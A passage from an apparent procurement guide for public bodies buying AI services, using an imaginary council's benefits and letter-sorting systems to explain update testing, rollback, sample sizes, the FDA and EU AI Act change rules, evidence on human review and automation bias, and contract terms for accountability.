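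A staged release sends only some cases to the new version at first. The council could start with 100 of its 2,000 monthly claims. If the new version mishandles every claim from a particular housing association, officers may notice before it handles all claims. But if a fault affects one claim in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 will show it. Harm such as a demand for repayment can take months to appear, so officers will usually see it only after the release is complete.

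If something goes wrong, the supplier can roll the service back to an earlier version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for rollbacks. Without criteria, staff may argue over whether a fault is serious enough to justify one. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to put rollback procedures in the contract.

A rollback changes only future outputs, so if the faulty version ran for ten days, somebody still has to find the letters it misfiled. If a log shows which version handled each letter, staff can run the faulty version's letters through the restored version and read the ones that the two versions filed differently. Anything the faulty version added to the service's memory or training data also remains until someone removes it.

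### How many cases a test needs

A version that is 95% accurate will, by chance, get 92 or fewer right in a sample of 100 cases about 13% of the time. Testers therefore need enough cases to tell a less accurate version from an unlucky sample.

Suppose the council wants to detect a fall in the letter service's accuracy from 95% to 92%. That may sound small, but the number of misfiled letters would rise from 50 to 80 a month. By convention, statisticians design a test to have 80% power, which means it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. They also set a 5% significance level, so that if the versions are equally accurate, the test wrongly reports a difference one time in 20. If each version sorts a separate sample of letters, the calculation is:

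letters per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall that the council wants to detect. The formula gives 1,055 letters, and a slightly fuller version gives about 1,060. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a smaller fall takes far more letters.

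The table's last column shows how long it would take to collect one version's sample from a group that sends 20 letters a month, such as residents who write in a particular minority language.

| Fall in accuracy from 95% to | Letters needed per version | Time to collect from a group sending 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 2½ months |
| 87% | 200 | 10 months |
| 90% | 435 | 22 months |
| 92% | 1,060 | 4 years 5 months |
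| 94% | 8,150 | 34 years |

The supplier can usually use fewer letters by running both versions on the same ones. Only the letters that exactly one version files correctly then affect the comparison. If the live version alone is right on 4% of letters and the candidate alone on 1%, the gap is still three points, but about 430 letters are enough. If the figures are 6% and 3%, the test needs about 780. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, it needs about 1,060 again, but in one set instead of two. A retrained copy of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, but a model from a different company may not.

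For a small council, the staff time needed depends on how hard it is to establish the right answer. A clerk who needs a minute per letter could sort 430 in just over seven hours. The four benefits officers together check 200 claims a month, so 430 claims would use up all their checks for more than two months, and 1,060 for more than five.

A small test can also give false reassurance. If a supplier tries 100 letters on each version, it has only about a 14% chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. The rest of the time, it could truthfully report "no significant fall in accuracy". The council should instead ask the supplier to show that any fall is smaller than an agreed margin (a non-inferiority test). A candidate then fails if there is too little evidence to show this.

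A council can't wait more than four years to find out whether an update harms a small group. The supplier can add extra letters from that group to the test set, or pool verified letters from several councils. Someone at the council can also read every letter from the group that the two versions handle differently. Five letters are too few for a statistical conclusion, but if all five mention the same local charity and the candidate sends them all to the wrong team, a clerk will see the problem.

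### Changes that regulators approve in advance

A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before it makes a significant change to an authorised medical device. Since a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The plan has three parts:

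- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software or people will release them, and whether every device will receive the same change.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and update the devices and tell their users.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

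One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without making it much worse at detecting real emergencies. The agency leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the agreed margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer could release a retrained version if tests showed it gave significantly fewer false alarms and still detected more than 88% of emergencies.

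In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before it sells the device for that purpose.

The FDA will consider plans in which software releases changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for those changes. Boundaries are harder to set for a chatbot than for an alarm. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific the planned changes can be and what limits automatic updates need, but leaves both questions open. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

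The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before selling a system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale or first use that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the supplier determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

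Under these rules, the imaginary council's supplier could plan to retrain the model every quarter on officers' findings and release each new version only if it passed stated tests. If the supplier later adapted the scores to decide whose payments to suspend, the model would need a new assessment because its purpose would have changed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A supplier might write only that it will "retrain periodically to maintain accuracy", from which a buyer would learn almost nothing. The FDA also reviews each American plan, whereas under the EU Act, suppliers of most high-risk systems for public services carry out the assessment themselves. A buyer should therefore ask to read the description of planned changes, since the buyer may be the first outsider to see it.

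### When a fix cannot wait

Approval takes time, and delaying a good fix can harm people. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in the EU to sell devices with a static model, which then loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change. The reform would introduce change plans under EU medical device law. The article warns that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, and that changes to innovative products often cannot be foreseen.

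This is a serious objection to slow approval, but a weaker one to approval itself. If a chatbot gives ten residents a day the wrong deadline, a two-day approval adds only 20 wrong answers. For urgent cases, the council and supplier can agree an emergency route. A named person could immediately switch off a feature, restore an earlier version or correct a document, and the supplier would run the full tests afterwards. The route should be limited to actions like these, which reduce what the service does, return it to a tested state or correct a known factual error. If the supplier can also use it to release newly trained models, it may treat every release as an emergency.

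Limits set beforehand can save time on routine changes. The council could let the supplier's software release a retrained model without approval as long as no weight moves by more than 0.1. But if the software retrained every night, eight releases could raise the weight for a changed rent from 1.2 to 2.0, the change that sent the claim in the first example to an officer. The limit therefore has to apply to the total change since a person last approved a version, as well as to each release.

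Even then, nightly checks on new data would be of limited use to the council. The officers make 200 findings a month, or about seven a day, which is too few to reveal anything less than a collapse in performance.

### When the old version disappears

A council that distrusts a proposed update may be able to stay on the current version, but only while someone keeps that version running. If the supplier rents its model from another company, that company decides when to retire it. Requests to the retired version then either fail or go to its replacement.

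The provider's notice period limits how much testing the council can do. Suppose the council needs one month for a parallel run, two months to verify cases and one month for a staged release. If the provider gives three months' notice, the council has to cut a step, overlap some steps or suspend the service. It can avoid this by testing the successor as soon as it becomes available, before the provider sets a retirement date for the old version. Retirement also limits rollback. If the successor fails, the supplier can only move to a version the provider still offers, which the council may never have tested.

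A supplier that runs its own copy of an open model avoids forced retirement, but the model can still drift, and someone has to maintain the software around it. The NHS guide, in *Can you manage and maintain this product after you adopt it*, advises buyers to plan from the outset for decommissioning a product.

The council should also run the old version on its full test set before the retirement date and save every output. It can then compare any later model with the old one on the same 430 letters, even after the old one is no longer available.

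## How well human review of individual decisions works

A new version of a service can pass every test and still get some cases wrong. At 95% accuracy, the council's letter-sorting service misfiles 50 of its 1,000 letters a month. Public bodies usually rely on staff to catch such errors. How many they catch depends partly on when they see an output, what information they see with it and how much time they have.

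### Before, during and after a decision

The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), points out that human judgement can enter while people design a system, while it runs, or after it has reached a decision. For decisions about individuals, a supplier that promises "human review" may mean any of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change |
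|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect (case review) | One case, the service's output and sometimes the reasons for it | That output, before it affects anyone |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Totals, alarms and a stream of outputs, many already in effect | Whether the service keeps running, and sometimes a single output |
| Sampling afterwards | A random selection of finished cases | The sampled decisions, if they can still be corrected, and future practice |
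| Review on appeal | One finished case and the person's objection to it | That decision, after it has taken effect |

Case review can stop an error before it does harm, but only in cases the software sends to a reviewer. The imaginary council's officers can't stop errors in claims that go straight to payment.

Monitoring suits services that are too fast for staff to review each case. A supervisor who watches a chatbot's statistics might notice that 120 residents have asked for a member of staff today instead of the usual 30. She can switch off the chatbot's answers on one topic within minutes, but she can't take back the answers it has already given. She may also miss a fault that affects only a few residents, because it barely changes the totals.

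Sampling is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. Suppose the service misfiled 50 of last month's 1,000 letters. If a clerk rereads a random sample of 50 letters, it will contain two or three of the misfiled ones on average. The council learns roughly how often the service goes wrong, but nearly all the misfiled letters stay misfiled.

An appeal gives the reviewer the affected person's own account, which the other arrangements usually lack. But it starts only when somebody complains. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, warns that many people have neither the knowledge nor the means to ask for a review, and that the harm can continue while they wait. If a service wrongly refuses 40 residents and one in ten of them appeals, the council hears from four of them. Residents who receive too much money have no reason to appeal.

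### How many minutes each case gets

Suppose a service flags 400 cases a day for two reviewers, who each have six working hours for the task. Together they have 720 minutes, or 1.8 minutes per case. The general formula is:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each reviewer has ÷ cases

If a proper check takes ten minutes, the two reviewers can check 72 of the 400 cases. Checking all 400 would take 12 reviewers.

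The reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. If they spend one minute on each of 300 simple cases, they have 4.2 minutes for each of the other 100. But if the service selects the simple cases, some of its errors may be among those that get one minute.

Before signing a contract, a buyer can estimate how much time reviewers will have for each case, because it knows its own staffing and can ask the supplier how many cases the service is likely to flag.

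### How many errors remain

Reviewers can let wrong outputs through and overturn correct ones. Suppose a service produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the wrong outputs but overturn 2% of the correct ones. They miss 70 errors and add 18 (2% of 900), which leaves 88. Their 48 overrides reduce the number of errors by 12.

For any service, the calculation is:

errors after review = W × (1 − c) + (N − W) × f

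N is the number of outputs and W is the number of wrong ones. Reviewers catch a share c of the wrong outputs and overturn a share f of the correct ones. The formula assumes that reviewers replace each error they catch with the right answer.

Review reduces errors only if reviewers catch more than they add. If they catch a share c of the errors and wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs, the service's own error rate must be higher than f ÷ (c + f), which in this example is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 6.25%. If the supplier releases a better version that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same reviewers catch six of them and add about 20, leaving about 34. The service would then make fewer errors without review, even though the reviewers are working as well as before.

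The council might still want the review, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose each of the service's 20 errors would wrongly stop a family's benefit, while each of the reviewers' errors delays a payment by a week. If the council considers a stopped benefit five times as serious as a delay, the harm without review is 100 (20 × 5). With review, 14 stopped benefits and 20 delays bring the harm to about 90 (14 × 5 + 20). A buyer therefore has to decide which errors matter most before judging whether review is worthwhile.

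### What happens when people and AI decide together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes the combined results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as in case review.

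To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the usual spread in individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, a small effect).

The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing an application. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance.

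The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, with a g of −0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects with the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
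| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Human involvement raised the number of errors from 27 to 31 per 100 hotel reviews, but lowered it from 27 to 10 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A public body that buys a service because it is more accurate than its own staff is in the situation where human involvement did worst. But if the law or the public would not accept full automation, the body should compare staff using the service with staff working alone, and 69% is much better than 55%.

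These experiments mostly predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the studies had tested the AI by itself.

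AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They describe these checks as small and call for larger independent audits. The results also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so buyers can't use them to predict how many errors a benefits officer will catch.

The two reviews differ on explanations. The 2024 review found that showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people using AI had a larger gain over people working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, for instance if software checked the arithmetic on a claim and an officer judged whether the claimant's circumstances met the rules. The researchers stress that neither finding establishes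 a cause.

Evidence from public services is just as mixed. Green cites research finding that London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

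### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human reviewers of an AI system that it had deliberately allowed to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used details such as age, education, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

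Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each reviewed 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring them or lending them money. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

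The warning did not protect the applicants. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, and with the fair model this preference disappeared. The generic model, which favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet even when the model clearly graded one applicant higher, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. An auditor who looked only at how often they disagreed with the model would have thought them independent, although it had shifted their choices against women.

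The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers on a screen, so the size of the effect may differ in a real office. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said that in such decisions they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

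Reviewers' prejudices can also affect whether they follow a prediction. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more when it supported their existing beliefs. In an experiment on predictions of teachers' performance, 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A similar experiment with 1,345 participants found no such pattern among civil servants, and neither experiment found automation bias. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

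### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Suppose reviewers accept 99% of a service's 1,000 outputs. If ten of the outputs were wrong, they may have caught every one. If 100 were wrong, they caught ten at most. The acceptance rate is the same, so a buyer also needs an independent estimate of how often the service is wrong. Together, the two figures set an upper limit:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

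With a 1% override rate and a 10% error rate, reviewers can't have caught more than 10% of the errors.

When reviewers accept many wrong outputs, automation bias is only one possible reason. The file may lack the document that would have revealed the error, or the reviewers may misunderstand the same rule that the service gets wrong. They may have only 1.8 minutes per case. To find out whether the output misled them, the council can give the same difficult cases to similar officers who don't see the output. If those officers get 85 out of 100 right, and officers who see wrong advice get only 60 right, the advice accounts for the difference of 25.

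According to Green, European and UK data protection authorities have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is reasonable grounds to investigate, but the override rate is a poor target because reviewers can raise it to look independent by overturning correct outputs. If the service made only ten errors and the reviewers caught them all, 20 extra overrides would add 20 errors.

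Sometimes no agreed right answer exists against which to check a reviewer's decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the example of hiring. A supplier may measure fairness with a statistic, but EU discrimination law depends more on context and the judgement of courts. If two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a shortlist is fair, it is hard to show that the system unduly influenced either of them.

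### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise staff discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He first objects that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Public bodies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

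Green's second objection follows from the first. If officials assume that reviewers will catch the errors, they may accept a system they would otherwise have rejected, and can later blame the reviewers. A council might justify buying a service that gets 20% of cases wrong by saying that "an officer always decides", even though no one has measured how many of those errors officers catch. He thinks a public body that wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

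One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is supposed to improve sentences and can only do so by changing some of them.

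Green proposes that a public body justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate before using one for high-stakes decisions. The body would have to show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves staff's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after it passed public review.

One reply to this argument is that review has purposes other than accuracy. A benefits officer can learn that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital, which the model may be unable to take into account. Green accepts that people deserve this individual attention but doubts that review reliably provides it, because people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures. The Dutch case is another reason for doubt, since officials looked at individual files and still applied harsh rules.

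Another reply to Green is that the evidence is less bleak than he suggests. People improved on the AI in the bird experiment and in many others where they were the better judges. Vaccaro and colleagues reject the conclusion that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and call for better ways of doing it. One promising way, which Green himself mentions, is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's output.

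A defender of human review could also object that Green sets a standard that unaided staff never had to meet. If a council can't prove that its reviewers catch errors, it may go back to a manual process that makes more errors. The experiments partly support this objection, because people did better on average with AI than without it. But Green's test includes comparing people's performance with and without AI, so a council that had done this could cite the result in its favour.

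None of these replies shows that a particular council's reviewers will catch a particular service's errors. Green therefore seems right to demand such evidence before a service is used for decisions that can seriously harm people. Public approval is a more demanding requirement, and it would be excessive for a tool that sorts letters.

### What the law counts as real review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn the article into a checklist for recruitment software, which they developed with an Italian bank. As they set it out, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

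- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The supplier can build some of the necessary measures into the system and leave others to the buyer. The buyer therefore needs to know which measures it is responsible for, especially as Article 14 concerns risks to fundamental rights as well as inaccurate outputs. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking when an override would be appropriate and how the system alerts reviewers to those situations. They also ask whether more than one person reviews each case, and what happens if the reviewers disagree.

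The article covers what overseers are able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Even if a supplier provides a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, the buyer's reviewers might still miss 70% of the errors.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, even if an employee's name is on the letter. The UK's data protection regulator took a similar position in 2020. Green quotes its guidance that a decision doesn't escape the rules on automated decisions "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it".

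"Meaningful" is still a matter of judgement. Green found no precise definition in the policies he surveyed, which predate the 2025 Act, but they all expected reviewers to have the competence and authority to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

A buyer has a good case that its human review meets those expectations if the officer compares a claim with the claimant's documents and can change the result without permission. It does not have a good case if the reviewer has 1.8 minutes, sees only the score and must ask a manager before changing it. If its review falls between these two examples, the buyer can strengthen its case by recording what its reviewers do in practice.

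### What a pilot can measure

A buyer can turn these expectations into tests. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that public bodies should specify in the tender how staff and an AI system will work together, instead of leaving this to the supplier. It divides the subject into five dimensions, and the right-hand column below gives an example of how a pilot could test each one.

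| Dimension | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | After reading the screen, can an officer explain to a colleague why the service flagged this claim? |
| Human oversight and control | Does an override take effect before the letter or payment goes out? |
| User competence and cognitive load | Do reviewers catch as many errors on the busiest day of the month as on a quiet one? |
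| Accountability and traceability | Can an auditor find the original output, the reviewer's decision and the model version in the log? |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | Do reviewers know when a new version has gone live, and do they still catch its errors? |

Abbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways to write such points into a procurement. A mandatory requirement sets a minimum, an evaluation criterion gives better bids more marks, and an acceptance condition states what the buyer will verify before the service goes live. One of their examples requires that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer also needs an acceptance condition that tests overrides in normal work. The researchers recommend testing with realistic scenarios and representative users, but they have not tried the scheme in a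 real procurement.

The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors. The council takes closed cases with verified answers, changes some of the service's outputs to wrong ones and mixes the cases, unmarked, into the reviewers' normal work. Staff running the test must keep planted outputs from reaching residents. The reviewers should know that a test will take place during the pilot, but not which cases belong to it. If every fifth case contains a planted error, they will probably look harder than usual. Fifty planted errors spread over five days, at 400 cases a day, would make up only 2.5% of the work.

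The council also needs cases in which the service was right, to measure how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors and overturn four of 200 correct outputs. These rates match the 30% and 2% in the earlier example, but with samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be 19% to 44% for errors caught and 1% to 5% for correct outputs overturned. If reviewers caught 30% of errors but overturned 5% of correct outputs, they would leave 115 errors in 1,000 outputs (70 missed and 45 introduced) instead of the original 100. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether review helped. Testing 1,000 correct outputs would narrow the range for correct outputs overturned to about 1.3% to 3.1%.

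The planted errors should vary, because reviewers who spot every impossible date may still miss a plausible score based on an outdated rent. To test for unequal treatment, the council can also prepare pairs of cases that differ only in the claimant's nationality and give the two cases in each pair to different reviewers. If reviewers correct the error more often for one nationality, the council has found a problem that the overall catch rate would not reveal.

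The council can use the same past cases to compare officers working alone, the service alone, and officers working with the service. It can also have some officers record their own view before they see the output. If those officers catch 25 of the 50 planted errors and their colleagues catch 15, the extra step may be worth the time.

The software can record how long each case stays open. An average of 1.8 minutes might mean that reviewers spend 20 seconds on most cases and ten minutes on a few, which could be sensible if those few need the closest review. A reviewer can leave a case open without reading it, so the council should compare each reviewer's times with the planted errors they caught.

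Override rates are more useful when calculated for each reviewer than for the whole team. If one officer overrides 1% of outputs and another 12%, they may have received different kinds of claim. The council can rule this out by assigning cases at random or giving both officers the same ones. If the difference remains, the result of a claim depends partly on which officer reviews it. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The council could give officers this data after the pilot and repeat the comparison when the supplier releases a new version, because reviewers may have learned to look for mistakes that the service no longer makes.

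Finally, the council should test whether reviewers have the authority to refuse an output. It can plant an error, ask reviewers to override it, and count the steps and the people who must give permission. Some public bodies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which can discourage careless changes. But if accepting an output takes one click and overriding it takes a six-minute form, each override uses the time for more than three other cases. A reviewer with a daily target of 200 cases then has a reason to accept an output even when she believes it is wrong.

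## Who is responsible and what the contract must fix

Suppose that in March a benefits officer reviewed the claim that scored 0.45, decided that the claimant had overstated her rent, and cut her payment. In September the claimant asks the council why it picked her claim and why it cut her payment.

### Tracing one disputed decision

The software picked the claim and the officer cut the payment, so the council has two decisions to explain. To explain the selection, it needs the model version, the input, the score and the cut-off that applied that day. To explain the payment decision, it needs to know who reviewed the claim and why.

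If the supplier saved the March version, the council can repeat the calculation that gave 0.45. Without the rent change, the score would have been 0.10, below the cut-off of 0.40, so the council can tell the claimant that the rent change led to the check.

Suppose the software retrains every night and keeps only the latest version. By September the weight for a changed rent has fallen to 1.5, and the same claim scores 0.33. An officer who reran the claim then would conclude that the service had no reason to select it, and the council would unknowingly give the claimant a false explanation.

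| What the council needs | Automatic retraining, no saved versions | Case review, no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Lost at the next retraining | Kept |
| Input | Kept, if the council stores the claim as it stood in March | Kept, but nobody knows which documents the officer read |
| Score | Lost unless the log recorded it that day | Kept, unless the officer's entry overwrote it |
| Cut-off | Lost if software also adjusts it and no log records it | Kept |
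| Reviewer | Kept | Lost, or reduced to a login name |
| Reason for the cut | Kept | Lost |

Better record-keeping would prevent all these losses without changing either design choice. A scoring model with 50 parameters takes up about 400 bytes, so a year of nightly versions would fit in a file smaller than most photographs. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a year of nightly copies would need 51 terabytes, but a supplier that trains only small added layers can save just those layers. If a one-line reason takes 20 seconds to type, the council's four officers would spend just over an hour a month between them recording reasons for 200 claims.

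### Duties that stay with an English council

The claimant will complain to the council, which also has the main legal duties in England. The Local Government Association says the equality duty stays with the council when it contracts work out, and covers monitoring as well as the first assessment. The association also advises councils to record how they considered equality, because they may need that record in court.

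Under data protection law, the council must assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. If it can't reduce a high risk enough, it must consult the regulator before processing starts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets people contest significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement and ask for a person to intervene. The council will struggle to reconsider a decision properly if it can't reconstruct how the decision was made.

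These assessments need updating when the product changes, but the council can't reassess a product that changes every night. Its assessment therefore has to cover how much the model may change and who will notice if it changes more than that.

The council also depends on the supplier for some of the evidence. In an example from the Local Government Association, a supplier reports that 95% of users are satisfied. Most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 in multi-generational households, which the council learns only because the contract requires results for each protected group.

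### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the imaginary council were in an EU country, its benefits service would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating eligibility for benefits by or for public authorities.

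The provider has to design, document and assess the system. Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That minimum is short for the disputed claim, because a log from March could be deleted in September, when the claimant writes in.

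A buyer can take on the provider's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A council that starts using a general chatbot to judge who qualifies for a benefit would fall under the third rule. The original provider must then normally supply information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If its terms exclude benefit decisions, the council could therefore take on a provider's duties without the original provider having to help.

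Retraining makes the second rule harder to apply. If council staff upload new examples and retrain the model themselves, the council appears to be making the modification. If staff only record findings and the supplier's software does the retraining, the supplier seems more likely to be making it, although the Act doesn't address this case directly. The contract should name the party that controls retraining, so that both sides agree on this before any dispute.

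The Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the benefits service, and until 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents the delay as a change for both providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions and deletions, so lawyers can use it to check the amended wording before copying the Act's duties into a contract.

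For a service that starts in October 2026, the delay means the buyer can rely only on the contract and other laws for 14 months.

### American federal purchases

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies buy AI. Under the memorandum, contracts must permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for example through terms on moving data and models elsewhere.

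The training ban concerns AI that other customers can use, so it would not by itself stop a supplier from retraining an agency's private copy of a model every night. The memorandum covers federal agencies, so states and cities have to write their own terms.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

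The legal duties described above fall on the reviewer's employer rather than on the reviewer. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers training, authority and support, so if an officer had only 1.8 minutes per case, the failure was largely her employer's. The British equality duty likewise falls on the council.

But those duties don't prevent the council from disciplining the officer, or the supplier from pointing out that she approved the output. The evidence may also be one-sided, because a typical log would show her name, the time and the click, but not that she had 200 cases that day or that the screen hid the reason for the score. To judge her fairly, the council should also record her caseload and what the screen displayed.

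Under Elish's idea, a reviewer can still be at fault. If the officer had ten minutes, the power to leave the payment alone and a letter from the landlord confirming the rent, ignoring the letter was her mistake. The Dutch benefits officials controlled how they handled each file but not which families the model selected, so it would be reasonable to hold them responsible only for how they handled the files.

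### Turning answers into terms

A supplier's answer on a questionnaire may be hard to enforce after the contract is signed, unless the contract includes it. The simplest remedy is to attach the completed questionnaire to the contract and require the supplier to tell the buyer before any answer stops being true. The buyer needs to plan this early, because the Local Government Association advises that contract clauses should be quantifiable, unambiguous and mentioned in the contract notice or tender documents.

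Gowling WLG, a British law firm, recommends matching liability to practical control. For the imaginary council, the supplier would be liable for the model and its updates, and the council for its staffing and any settings it changes. Both have some control over officers' corrections, since the council produces them and the supplier decides whether to train on them.

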